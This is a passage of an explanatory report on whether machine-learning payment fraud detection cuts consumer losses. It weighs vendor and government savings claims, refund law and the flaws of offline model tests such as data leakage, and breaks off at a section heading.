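# Does machine-learning fraud detection reduce consumer losses? The evidence

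## How fraud detection works and who bears the losses

Payment fraud detection means picking out, among millions of ordinary payments, the few that a criminal has made or arranged, if possible before the money leaves. Banks, card networks, payment companies and online shops all do it, and most large ones use machine-learning models that learn from past payments what fraud tends to look like. British banks stopped £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for the country's banks and payment firms, which compiles the report from its members' returns. Criminals still took £1.28 billion, the most since 2021. These figures do not show whether detection reduces consumers' losses, because that depends on who ends up paying for fraud and how much criminals would have taken without these systems.

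### One payment, from checkout to dispute

When a criminal uses stolen card details to buy a phone online, the card issuer, and often the shop's payment company, has a fraction of a second to decide whether to let the payment through. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, where the whole decision has to finish within 250 milliseconds. Fetching the customer's payment history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The history holds up to 300 earlier payments, each with its amount, its age and details of the card, device and network connection. A model then takes about 47 milliseconds on average to turn this history into a risk score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.

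The history matters because a single payment often shows little sign of fraud. In one sequence from Ant's records, the system rejected a payment, and the next attempt came from the same device and internet address with a new card. After a second rejection, both the card and the device changed, but the address stayed the same. The third attempt, two minutes after the first, went through. Any one of those payments might pass for a normal purchase, but together they look like someone trying to get around the system's checks.

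A fraud score affects a payment only when a firm ties the score to an action. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) sets out a scheme that approves payments below a lower threshold, declines those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to review. Firms can also delay a payment, ask for extra proof of identity or show the customer a warning. Ant instead intervenes on only the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores, because interventions also disrupt honest customers. Staffing can limit the number of interventions too. The card system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises a small, fixed number of alerts a day.

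Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that a detection system flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. For example, a system might be able to intervene on 5,000 of a million payments, when 1,000 of the million are fraudulent. If 300 of the 5,000 it flags are fraudulent, its recall is 30% and its precision is 6%. Intervening more often raises recall and usually lowers precision, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the number of interventions.

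Nobody knows until later whether the score was right. The cardholder sees the phone on a statement and disputes it, and the bank reverses the payment. This reversal, called a chargeback, can come months after the purchase. Investigators are quicker. At most banks and card networks, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), an analyst looks into payments that score above a threshold, and the findings become new detection rules or training data. The 2018 card system therefore blends two models, one that learns from investigators' recent verdicts and one that learns from labels that arrive later. Speed matters because fraud and normal spending both change until a trained model no longer fits them, a problem called concept drift. However, *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) points out that not every online shop can afford investigators.

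This feedback is incomplete because a payment that the system refuses never leads to a chargeback, so nobody finds out whether it was fraud. Some firms send a random sample of payments to analysts whatever their scores, which recovers some of the missing information. Han and colleagues went further with Ant's small-merchant business. For eight weeks they had competing models score payments without acting on the scores, then waited to see which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

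### Rules, trained models and anomaly detection

The oldest way to produce an alert is a fixed rule, such as "refuse any purchase above £500 from a new device abroad". Rules are easy to understand, and a bank can write one within hours of spotting a new type of fraud. But they are imprecise, and a criminal who keeps testing them will eventually find that a £499 purchase goes through.

Supervised models replace the hand-written condition with one learned from examples. The firm labels past payments as fraudulent or legitimate and trains a model to tell them apart using many weak signals at once. The labels are the weak point because confirmed frauds are rare, arrive late, and include only the kinds of fraud that someone has already recognised. Ant's digital-wallet business had only 732 positive examples in its training data. To work around the shortage, the company first trains a model on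 24.5 million unlabelled customer histories to match the earlier part of each history to what came next, then fits the model to the few labels. Another Ant system, described in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generates synthetic payment sequences and mixes them with real ones to retrain the detectors.

Anomaly detection does not need transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. It models what is normal for a customer or a shop and flags departures from it. It can therefore catch new kinds of fraud, but it also flags legitimate spending that is unusual for the customer, such as purchases on a honeymoon. For that reason, firms tend to combine methods. In the system that *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes, a conventional model and a rule engine quickly screen every payment, and a large language model handles only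 the risky or ambiguous cases.

Banks have used machine learning to detect fraud since the early 1990s. HNC Software began selling Falcon, which scores card payments with a neural network, in 1992, and by 1994 Mellon Bank in the United States was running a neural network on its credit card accounts. A bank that installs a new model today is therefore usually replacing an older one. Ant, for example, compared its new system with a machine-learning model that it already refitted regularly. Such comparisons can show that a newer model performs better than an older one, but not how much fraud there would be without machine learning. Few places have a clean baseline from before machine learning with which to estimate that.

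### Two kinds of fraud, and who pays for each

A stolen-card purchase is unauthorised fraud because the criminal makes the payment without the account holder's consent. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, or a scam, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The victim may think they are paying a solicitor when the money is going to a thief, or may pay the person they intended to pay, but for an investment that does not exist.

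Scams are harder to detect because the customer makes the payment on their own phone and passes every identity check, so most of the usual signals suggest that the payment is legitimate. Detection has to rely on the payee and the pattern of payments, but UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small sums that do not look unusual. It adds that victims who believe in the payee are likely to go ahead whatever warning appears. Fraud labels also arrive later for scams, since people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a fraud.

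The law treats the two kinds very differently. For unauthorised fraud, the victim's bank generally has to refund the money first and can dispute the claim afterwards. In *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of a Polish customer who had typed her bank login into a fake website and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund, alleging gross negligence. The court held that the bank had to refund her immediately and could pursue her for the money later if it could prove the negligence. A bank can withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects that the customer is the fraudster and reports that suspicion to the authorities.

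US law caps a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. For debit cards and electronic transfers, the cap starts at $50 and rises to $500 if the customer is slow to report a lost card. If a fraud appears on a statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, there is no cap on losses from later transfers. The bank either bears the remaining loss or passes it to the merchant. Under card-network rules, the merchant usually pays for a chargeback on an online purchase, unless the card issuer authenticated the buyer at checkout.

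The UK now goes furthest in requiring banks to refund scam victims. Since 7 October 2024, under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), a victim's bank must refund payments made through the two main domestic transfer systems, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The receiving bank pays half, which gives it a reason to look for criminals among its own account holders. Banks can refuse to refund a grossly negligent customer unless that customer is vulnerable. The rules exclude payments abroad and money that a victim moves to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange before sending it to the criminal. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that independent reviewers credited the UK's scam policies with lower losses in their first year.

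EU law has so far given a refund right only for unauthorised payments. A new regulation, scheduled for a final vote in Parliament on 14 December 2026, would extend that right to one kind of scam. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a bank would have to refund a consumer manipulated by a criminal posing as that same bank. This provision would apply from 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and would not cover payments to a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser. A drafting text from the Council of the EU justifies this limit on the grounds that refunding every scam would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less careful. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, online platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after a warning would be liable to the banks that refunded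 the victims.

In the United States, the federal caps on customer liability apply only to unauthorised transfers. A customer who knowingly sent the money has no general federal right to a refund, even if a scammer deceived them.

### From attempted fraud to net consumer loss

These rules make it possible to say what consumers themselves lose. Gross loss is all the money that criminals take, before any recovery or refund. Net consumer loss is the part that victims never get back:

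net consumer loss = attempted fraud × share not stopped × share not refunded

Detection affects the middle term and refund rules affect the last. The UK figures for 2025 show how much the result differs between the two kinds of fraud.

| UK, 2025 | Unauthorised fraud | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | £1.68bn | no published figure |
| Gross loss | £703.4m | £576.4m |
| Attempted (stopped plus lost) | £2.38bn | unknown |
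| Share not stopped | 30% | unknown |
| Share not refunded | under 2% of cases | 39% of value |
| Net loss to victims | roughly £14m | £222m |

The £14 million is an estimate. The banks' own trade body, UK Finance (2025), reports that more than 98% of unauthorised cases were fully refunded. That is a share of cases, not money, so victims lose more than the estimate if the unrefunded cases are larger than average. Even if they lost several times as much, the gap between the columns would remain wide. Scams made up 45% of the money stolen and probably more than 90% of the money victims never recovered.

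Of the £222 million, £181 million came from personal accounts and the rest from businesses and other organisations. Investment scams accounted for £115 million, more than half of the total, and their victims got back only 48% of their money. UK Finance (2026) reports that banks returned 61% of all scam losses in 2025, while the regulator's figure for losses covered by its rules was 89%. Much of the unrefunded loss therefore falls outside the refund rules. Payments abroad alone accounted for £69.6 million of scam losses. The planned EU refund right would cover even less of a mix of scams like the UK's, since impersonation of banks and police together caused under a tenth of UK scam losses.

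The value of better detection to consumers depends heavily on whether it prevents unauthorised payments or scams. If British banks cut unauthorised losses by a tenth and refund rates stayed the same, firms would save about £69 million and victims a little over £1 million. The same proportional cut in scam losses would save victims about £22 million. Banks and merchants may or may not pass their savings on through lower fees and prices. Customers also benefit directly when a bank stops a stolen card, because they avoid the cancelled card, the phone calls and the worry, but they save very little money.

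### Losses compared with what

Multiplying the three terms gives a correct total for a given year, but it does not explain what caused that total, because the terms affect one another. A bank that must refund scams has more reason to stop them, and a criminal whose attempts are repeatedly refused may try more often or go elsewhere. A claim that detection reduced losses compares actual losses with a counterfactual, the losses that would have occurred without that detection, which nobody observes directly.

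The three attempts in Ant's records show that a tally of stopped payments can be far from the losses actually prevented. Suppose all three were for the same £900 phone, and two were refused before one succeeded. A firm that counts every refusal would report £1,800 of prevented fraud and £900 lost, even though the criminal got the phone. Its prevention rate would be 67%, close to the 70% that UK banks report for unauthorised fraud. If the firm had refused nothing, the loss might also have been £900, or far more if an easy first success had brought the criminal back the next day with a hundred other cards.

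The measured benefit of a fraud detection system also depends on what it is compared with. Almost any system would look valuable compared with no controls at all. A firm choosing its next model needs to compare it with the current one, and can do so fairly by randomly assigning payments to the two models. Even then, the firm can observe only its own payments. If a criminal takes the refused card details to a shop that uses another payment company, the firm records a saving, but the cardholder's bank still has to refund the fraud.

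## What companies and governments claim to have saved

Most of the well-known figures for fraud stopped by AI come from companies that sell fraud detection. Visa and Mastercard run card payment networks and also sell banks risk scores and other fraud tools. Some of their figures count refused payments, and others describe how much more fraud a new model catches. Few measure losses, and hardly any compare losses with what they would have been without the tools.

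### The main claims

Finextra reported Visa's best-known claim, that it helped block $40 billion in fraudulent activity in 2023, nearly double the amount in 2022. A Visa executive told Reuters, in remarks reposted by Moomoo, that the total covered 80 million transactions, an average of about $500 each. Visa announced $40 billion again for 2024, this time describing it as "attempted fraud".

In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Visa switched from reporting dollars to reporting transactions. It said it had "blocked nearly twice as many fraudulent ecommerce transactions" as the year before, an extra 400,000 a day, and had cut the e-commerce fraud rate by 8%. According to a footnote, the comparison is between the first three quarters of fiscal 2025 and the whole of fiscal 2024. Visa's fiscal year starts in October, so the 2025 figure includes the Christmas season but omits July to September.

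The most recent claims are about specific products and attacks. In September 2026, Visa (2026) announced that A2A Protect, a tool that scores transfers between bank accounts, raises fraud detection by 75% in its first six months and stops "over 50% more fraud". Visa named no study or bank behind either number and gave no baseline for the 50%. In November, Visa (2026) reported that enumeration, in which software submits thousands of combinations of card details until a bank approves one, had grown 35% in a year. It said its staff had blocked 200% more of these attempts than in the previous six months, and that fraud losses on card details found this way had fallen 21.4% in a year.

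Mastercard (2023) said its AI had stopped more than $35 billion in fraud losses over three years, and a later, undated Mastercard page gives $21 billion for the latest 12 months. In February 2024 the company announced that a new version of its card-scoring product would raise detection by 20% on average and by as much as 300% in some cases. The announcement, carried by FF News, attributes those gains to "initial modelling", so they were apparently projections, not results from banks using the product. TechInformed notes that a companion claim about fewer false positives also came from Mastercard's own analysis.

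Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, screens them with a tool called Radar. In May 2025 it said that a new model had raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large merchants from 59% to 97%. Card testers try stolen numbers on small purchases to learn which cards still work, so catching them can prevent larger thefts. These percentages measure the share of attacks detected, not how much money cardholders or shops would have lost.

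Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, came closer to measuring harm. In November 2024 it said that its customers' scam losses had halved and that the number of frauds they reported had fallen by 30%, and it partly credited generative AI. However, the bank had also begun to delay or refuse some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and to warn customers when a payee's name did not match the account. Reported scam losses were also falling across Australia. The bank's before-and-after figures therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from its models.

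### How firms count prevented fraud

Firms calculate prevented fraud by adding up the payments they refused and believe were fraudulent. This total can be far larger than the money saved, even if it records the refusals accurately.

Retries are one reason, as the three attempts in Ant's records showed. A card's credit limit makes the problem worse. If a stolen card has $2,000 of credit left, the criminal can take at most that much, but ten failed attempts at a $500 purchase would add $5,000 to the total. Enumeration is the extreme case, because most guesses match no usable card and refusing them saves nothing directly. Stopping the attack does protect the few real cards that the software would have found, but the number of refused guesses is a poor guide to how many there are.

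Some of the refused payments were also legitimate. Visa (2026) credited its operations centre with blocking tens of millions of "suspected fraud" transactions, and reported blocking 144% more suspicious activity over a Black Friday weekend than a year earlier. Refused payments produce no chargebacks, so a firm usually cannot check whether its suspicions were right. In the earlier example of a system that flags 5,000 payments and catches 300 frauds, counting every flagged payment as prevented fraud would overstate the number of frauds prevented nearly seventeenfold. Visa may well filter out likely mistakes before it publishes a total, but outsiders can't tell how many remain.

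Scammers, like card thieves, may also get the money another way. If a bank blocks a transfer, the victim may send the money from an account at another bank, and the first bank still counts the full amount as a saving.

Finally, the total for prevented fraud rises when criminals attempt more fraud. Suppose a bank always stops 70% of attempted fraud by value. If attempts rise from £100 million to £200 million, prevented fraud doubles from £70 million to £140 million. The bank could truthfully report a record year for fraud prevention, even though losses also doubled, from £30 million to £60 million. UK banks' published totals for prevented fraud have the same weakness.

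Something like this probably explains much of Visa's 2025 result. If the number of attempts had stayed constant, 400,000 more refusals a day would have meant 400,000 fewer successful frauds a day. But the fraud rate fell by only 8%, while the total value of payments on Visa's network grew by nearly 8%. If e-commerce grew at about the same pace and the rate is a share of value, the amount of fraud that got through hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that attempts nearly doubled along with refusals, and that many of them were cheap and automated. Visa could fairly call it an achievement to hold losses steady against nearly twice as many attempts, but that depends on how much money would have been lost to the extra attempts if Visa had let them through, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

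In the headline of its 2025 announcement about its scam team, Visa said it had "prevented more than $350 million in attempted fraud", but in the text it said it had "saved victims $350 million". David Capezza, Visa's chief risk officer for Europe, made a weaker claim in *Visa announces latest milestone for pioneering Scam Disruption Unit* (2026), where he put the team's total since its creation at $2.6 billion of fraud attempts "identified". Visa may identify a scam after many of its victims have already paid. Even the most concrete case in the 2025 announcement involves a forecast. Visa shut down nearly 12,000 merchant accounts that had been signing up dating-site users for recurring charges, and valued the losses this prevented at more than $37 million, or about $3,000 per account. Visa must have estimated this figure, since the merchants never took the money, and the estimate holds only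 if the scammers did not open new accounts.

### From one bank to "almost £100 million"

In July 2023 Mastercard announced Consumer Fraud Risk, a tool that scores bank transfers for signs of a scam. TSB, a mid-sized British bank, had been using it for four months. Mastercard wrote that if every bank matched TSB's performance, the UK scam payments prevented in a year would come to "almost £100 million".

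A note to the announcement gives the precise figure as £97 million, calculated from the UK's total APP losses in 2022, which were £485.2 million. Mastercard's white paper *Using AI and collaboration to prevent consumer payment scams* supplies the percentage used. It reports that TSB detected 20% more APP fraud with the tool, and 20% of £485.2 million is £97 million.

That calculation treats a 20% rise in detection as a 20% fall in losses, and the two are equal only in a special case. Call the share of attempted scam money that banks already stop *r*. Losses are then the remaining 1 − *r*. If detection rises by a fifth, banks stop 1.2*r*, and losses fall by 0.2*r*. As a proportion of the original losses, the fall is:

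0.2*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

This equals 20% only when *r* is one half. The saving therefore depends heavily on how good the banks were before they bought the tool:

| Scam money already stopped | Stopped after a 20% rise | Fall in losses | Saving on £485.2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2.2% | £11m |
| 30% | 36% | 8.6% | £42m |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | £97m |
| 60% | 72% | 30% | £146m |

The true saving could be larger than Mastercard's figure or a small fraction of it. UK banks don't publish a figure for the scam payments they stop, so nobody outside the industry can tell which row applies.

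The extrapolation also depends on the tool having caused the whole improvement at TSB, although a bank's fraud team rarely changes only one thing in four months. It depends on the gain lasting a year, although scammers had barely had time to notice the tool. Mastercard also assumed that other banks would gain as much as TSB, whatever systems they already had. But TSB had more reason than most banks to act on a warning, because it had promised since 2019 to refund fraud victims. The savings would also be smaller if scammers talked victims into retrying stopped payments by another route.

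It is also unclear who would keep the money. Mastercard described it as "saved across the UK" in its announcement, but as savings for "U.K. banks" in its white paper. Banks returned about 59% of APP losses to victims in 2022. At that rate, even if the £97 million figure were right, consumers would have saved about £40 million and banks the rest.

A year later, when 11 UK banks had used the tool, Mastercard (2024) cited Payment Systems Regulator figures for 14 of the country's largest banks. Their APP losses fell 12% in 2023, from £389 million to £341 million. Mastercard did not directly credit the tool for the fall, but it included the figure in an announcement about the tool's success. It did not compare banks that used the tool with banks that didn't, and every bank had a reason to tighten its controls because the regulator was preparing to make refunds compulsory.

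The same announcement puts total UK losses for 2023 at £460 million, only 5% (about £25 million) below the £485.2 million in Mastercard's own earlier calculation. Several of the biggest banks were adopting the tool that year. Subtracting the 14 large banks' losses from the national totals suggests that losses elsewhere rose from about £96 million to about £119 million, but this estimate is rough because the two series differ in coverage. Scammers may have moved to smaller firms, or the two sets of data may just count cases differently. By 2025, APP losses had climbed to £576.4 million.

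### Vendor figures in academic papers

Claims like these gain authority when researchers repeat them. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (Fariha, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested several anomaly detectors on a year of card payments, then described the benefits of commercial products using the vendors' own pages.

The article's figures are inconsistent. Its account of Stripe Radar says the tool cuts the volume of fraudulent charges by over 50%, but a later passage on return on investment says merchants who use Radar see chargebacks fall by up to 40%, worth about $2.4 billion a year. Both statements cite the same Stripe page. Fraudulent charges and chargebacks are not quite the same thing, but the article does not explain the difference. It also gives two figures for the fall in bank fraud losses from Visa's card-scoring system, up to 40% in one place and 35% in the other,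 again citing a single Visa page.

The conclusion repeats some of these figures without citing any source. Fariha and colleagues list "40% lower fraud losses" among the economic benefits of systems such as Radar and Visa's, and leave out the "up to". A reader could easily mistake the figure for a research finding, and another author could then cite a journal article for what began as a maximum on a sales page. The researchers never ran any of the commercial products, so their experiments do not test the figure.

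### The US Treasury's billion dollars

The most widely cited government claim comes from the US Treasury, which makes payments for most federal agencies. In October 2024 it announced that it had prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Nextgov/FCW's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* breaks down the total. Risk-based screening prevented $500 million, identifying high-risk transactions prevented $2.5 billion, and changes to payment schedules prevented $180 million. The Treasury said machine learning helped it recover the remaining $1 billion, which was from cheque fraud.

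Treasury attributes only the $1 billion to machine learning, although it also uses the technology elsewhere. The $4 billion also includes improper payments, which include honest errors such as an agency sending the wrong amount. The baseline of $652.7 million is hard to check. Treasury officials told Nextgov/FCW that it included $154.9 million prevented and $346.2 million recovered, which leaves about $152 million unaccounted for. A spokesperson declined to give examples because of "the nature of the schemes".

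Recovery is a firmer measure than prevention in that the money has actually come back, but it does not show what machine learning added. The Treasury reclaimed money on forged cheques long before it had these models. Early in 2024 the department credited the same cheque-fraud process with $375 million in fiscal 2023, and said that cheque fraud had risen 385% nationwide since the pandemic. With more money available to recover, even a system that had not improved would bring in more. The government can reclaim the amount of a forged Treasury cheque from the bank that cashed it, so some of the recovered money is a loss that moved from taxpayers to banks.

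The sums are also small compared with total fraud losses. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, based on data from 2018 to 2022. The Treasury's full $4 billion is less than 2% of the lower figure. GAO's chief scientist testified that AI could help find suspicious patterns but needs error-free data and skilled staff, which some federal programmes lack. The testimony did not assess the Treasury's savings, and there appears to be no public audit of the $1 billion.

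### What auditors found at Medicare

Auditors did check an earlier government system. Since 2011, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has used predictive models known as the Fraud Prevention System to find suspicious billing in claims from doctors and suppliers. The system sends leads to investigators. Congress required the health department to report the savings each year and its inspector general, an independent auditor, to certify them.

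| Year of operation | Savings the department identified | Savings the inspector general certified | Certified return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $115.4m | none | none |
| Second | $210.7m | $54.2m | $1.34 |
| Third | $454.0m | $133.2m | $2.84 |

In the first year the inspector general found invalid assumptions in the department's method and did not certify the result. In the next two years the inspector general certified 26% and 29% of the headline figure. Much of the gap came from money that Medicare had identified but was unlikely to collect. For example, a clinic that had overbilled by $1 million might have closed or have nothing left to repay. The department counted the full overpayment as identified savings, while the certified figure allowed for how much Medicare could expect to get back.

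Even after the cuts to its claimed savings, the system paid for itself in both years, and its return improved. The audits therefore support the claim that predictive models saved public money, but only somewhat more than a quarter of the advertised amount. They did not estimate what would have happened without the system, and human investigators might have caught some of the same clinics later. The same reduction can't be applied directly to card payments, because a refused transaction leaves no debt to collect, but Visa and Mastercard face no comparable requirement to have their totals certified.

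### The firms' defence

Firms that publish these numbers have information that outsiders lack. When a customer sends money to a scammer, the customer's bank normally knows little about the receiving account. Mastercard's tool draws on the five years the company had spent helping UK banks trace stolen money through mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move it. Paul Davis, TSB's head of fraud prevention, said the bank could now see both ends of a payment for the first time, and Mastercard reports that he ranked the gain among the largest from any single fraud project he had worked on. This is good reason to believe that the tool catches scams TSB would otherwise have missed, even if the £97 million figure is unreliable. Firms also have reason to keep a model's signals secret, since publishing them would help criminals avoid detection, but this hardly applies to total losses or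 the method used to calculate savings.

Banks also argue that they have their own money at stake. Because British banks now refund most fraud victims, a bank that buys a useless tool pays for both the tool and the fraud. The fact that banks keep buying these systems is some evidence that the systems work, but each bank judges a tool by its own losses. If the tool only drives criminals to a competitor, the bank still gains and will renew the contract, while consumers as a whole lose as much as before.

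The card networks' incentives are more mixed, because card issuers and merchants bear most of the fraud losses while the networks sell tools to prevent them. Visa's value-added services, which include its risk tools, brought in nearly $11 billion of its $40 billion revenue in fiscal 2025. *Visa Acquires BioCatch to Enhance Fraud Detection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Visa has since completed its purchase of BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, and will add BioCatch's products to its own. The purchase suggests that Visa thinks the technology has value, but Visa also profits whenever banks believe that it works.

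Forter and Kount, which screen purchases for online shops, offer a chargeback guarantee, under which they compensate the shop if a purchase they approved turns out to be fraudulent. Because the vendor loses money when it approves a fraudulent purchase, the guarantee is stronger evidence than a percentage in a press release. However, the vendor can also protect itself by refusing doubtful customers, and the guarantee does not cover the sales the shop loses as a result.

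Banks adopted Mastercard's UK tool at different times during 2023, and the company presumably knows when each bank switched it on. It could compare each bank's scam losses before and after that date with those of banks still waiting for the tool. That would show the tool's effect much better than four months of data from TSB.

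## Tests on past transactions

Most academic studies of fraud detection take old payments that a bank has already labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, train a model on some of them, and compare its scores for the rest with the known outcomes. This design is inexpensive and puts no customer's money at risk. Researchers can also test several models on the same payments, which vendors' before-and-after figures do not allow. The results often look impressive. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier, 2025) reviews a series of card-fraud studies, of which several report accuracy above 97% and one reports catching every fraud.

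### Measuring success when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of payments that a model classifies correctly, is close to useless here because fraud is rare. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. A bank that judged models by accuracy would therefore prefer it to the system in the earlier example, which flagged 5,000 of a million payments and caught 300 of the 1,000 frauds. That system wrongly flagged 4,700 legitimate payments and missed 700 frauds, a total of 5,400 mistakes, so its accuracy was 99.46%.

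Many researchers therefore report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. The AUC does not reflect how rare fraud is. A model that catches 90% of frauds while flagging 5% of legitimate payments would normally have an AUC above 0.9, where the maximum is 1. But if 1,000 of a million payments were fraudulent, it would flag 900 frauds and 49,950 legitimate payments, so its precision would be under 2%.

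Average precision shows this weakness. To calculate it, a researcher works down the model's ranking from the most suspicious payment, notes the precision each time a fraud appears, and averages these values. A model that ranked payments at random would score 0.5 on AUC but only about 0.001 on average precision.

A bank can act on only a few payments, so a more practical measure is how much fraud a system catches within an intervention budget, the share of payments on which it may intervene. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues tested models under such a limit. They replayed more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, one day at a time. Each day the models ranked the new payments, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards. The models received the correct labels for payments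 on those cards immediately and for all other payments a week later.

The best design was the kind of blend described earlier, combining investigators' verdicts with later labels. In ten months of data from 2014 and 2015, an average of 37 of the 100 cards it picked each day were compromised, against 25 for a model that pooled all the labels. A model trained only on investigators' verdicts also found more compromised cards than the pooled model, 32 a day, but it had a lower AUC, 0.87 against 0.91.

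Even so, the figure of 37 cards a day does not measure how much money the alerts would save. In this system, the payments that triggered the alerts had already gone through, so an alert could prevent only later purchases on the same card. The saving from each alert depends on how much more the criminal could have spent.

### What fewer false positives are worth

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, estimated the monetary value of their result. The team, from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, started with 900 million card payments made over roughly three years. For a sample of these, software automatically calculated more than 200 features, many of them from the card's history, such as its average purchase and the number of countries where the customer had used it. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes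 of many decision trees, tested it on 1.85 million other payments, and compared it with the risk scores from BBVA's existing system.

They estimated that a missed fraud cost the bank the full amount, assuming that it refunds the customer. For a false positive, they counted the loss of the interchange fee, the 1.75% of a purchase that the card issuer earns, and assumed that half of the refused purchases never go through on that card.

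| 1.85m test payments | Existing system | New model, first version | New model, weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments flagged | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Frauds missed | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Lost fees | €319,422 | €39,342 | €183,503 |
| Value of missed frauds | €125,138 | €638,941 | €71,564 |
| Total cost | €444,560 | €678,283 | €255,066 |

The first version of the new model would have lost the bank money. With every system set to catch at least 89% of frauds, it cut false positives by 81%, but the frauds it missed were worth five times as much as those the old system missed. BBVA's old system was evidently good at catching large frauds. The researchers then multiplied each score by the amount of the payment before deciding which payments to flag. With this change, the new model missed almost exactly as many frauds as the old one, but those frauds were worth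 43% less, and the total cost fell by about €190,000.

Nearly three-quarters of that saving, about €136,000, is fees that the bank would have kept. The remaining €54,000 is prevented fraud, which the researchers assumed the bank would have refunded anyway. Cardholders would have had fewer purchases refused but saved almost no money.

BBVA did not save the €190,000, since the researchers had not yet tested the model on live payments. All the test payments came from cards that had been used fraudulently at some point, so about 2.3% of them were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.014% across the bank's records. On ordinary cards, a much larger share of the flagged payments would be legitimate. To catch 89% of the fraudulent payments, the bank's existing scores had to flag 16% of the legitimate payments in the test. It seems unlikely that the bank ran its system at that setting, so the model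 may have outperformed a version of the old system that was never in use.

### Training on the future

Wedge and colleagues kept the proportion of fraud equal in each part of their data and do not mention splitting it by date. Many other studies split payments at random. A model may then be trained on Thursday's payments and tested on Wednesday's, an advantage no bank has. The same stolen card may also appear in both the training and test data, so the model can score well by memorizing the card. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore removed the card number from their models' inputs, since a real bank blocks a card after the first fraud it detects.

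*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) estimates how much a random split raises the AUC on card-fraud data compared with a chronological split. The increase was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 payments, but only 0.013 in the full set of about 284,000. A reader therefore can't tell from the headline score whether a random split inflated it by a large or trivial amount.

The card data that researchers reuse most often are a small, anonymised part of the records that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked with. They cover 284,807 payments over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Even a strictly chronological test can therefore show only whether a model works a few hours later, not whether it still works after three months. For privacy, the publishers replaced nearly all the original details with 28 numerical summaries, so researchers cannot reconstruct a card's history, which is where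 Wedge and colleagues found their best signals. If a team holds back a fifth of the data for testing, it has only about 98 frauds to find. A measured recall of 80% could then easily reflect a true figure anywhere from 72% to 88%, so a two-point lead over a rival model is weak evidence that a model is better.

Some of the near-perfect scores come from a mistake in preparing the data. Because frauds are so rare, researchers often create extra ones for training by blending pairs of similar real frauds. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, blends of the same frauds end up in both, so the test set contains near-copies of training examples. Hayat and Magnier found this error, or signs of it, in many of the studies they reviewed. When they deliberately made the same error, a very simple neural network reached 99.9% recall. In *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), deliberately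 making the error raised average precision on card data by more than 0.15.

When many teams test many models on the same payments, the top score also depends partly on which model happens to suit those payments. Pande and Zeng (2026), in *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, measured a similar effect with simulated data. They chose combinations of fraud rules that met a target for precision or recall on 1,500 records, then checked them on new records from the same simulation. About 21% of the chosen combinations missed the target, compared with 4.5% when they used 150,000 records to choose.

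*SR-Fraud* (2026) avoids most of these problems. It replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in the order they happened, and released each week's outcomes two weeks late. It compared its own language-model system, which gains new rules from a weekly review, with CatBoost, a widely used decision-tree model. The sample contained 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent.

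Their system's recall was 12.3 percentage points higher than that of a CatBoost model that they never retrained, but it also blocked 6.08% of payments, while CatBoost blocked 5%. When they let CatBoost block the same number, the lead shrank to 8.2 points. Against a CatBoost model that they retrained every month, the lead was 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 10.4, so the two may be equally good. Measured by the value of the fraud caught, the lead was only 1.9 points.

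The new system did much better than the retrained CatBoost model in one week, when criminals launched a burst of 206 small frauds of a kind missing from the training data. When both blocked the same number of payments, the new system caught about 24 percentage points more of the burst. A random split would probably have hidden this difference, because CatBoost would have trained on part of the burst.

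### Payments whose outcome nobody learns

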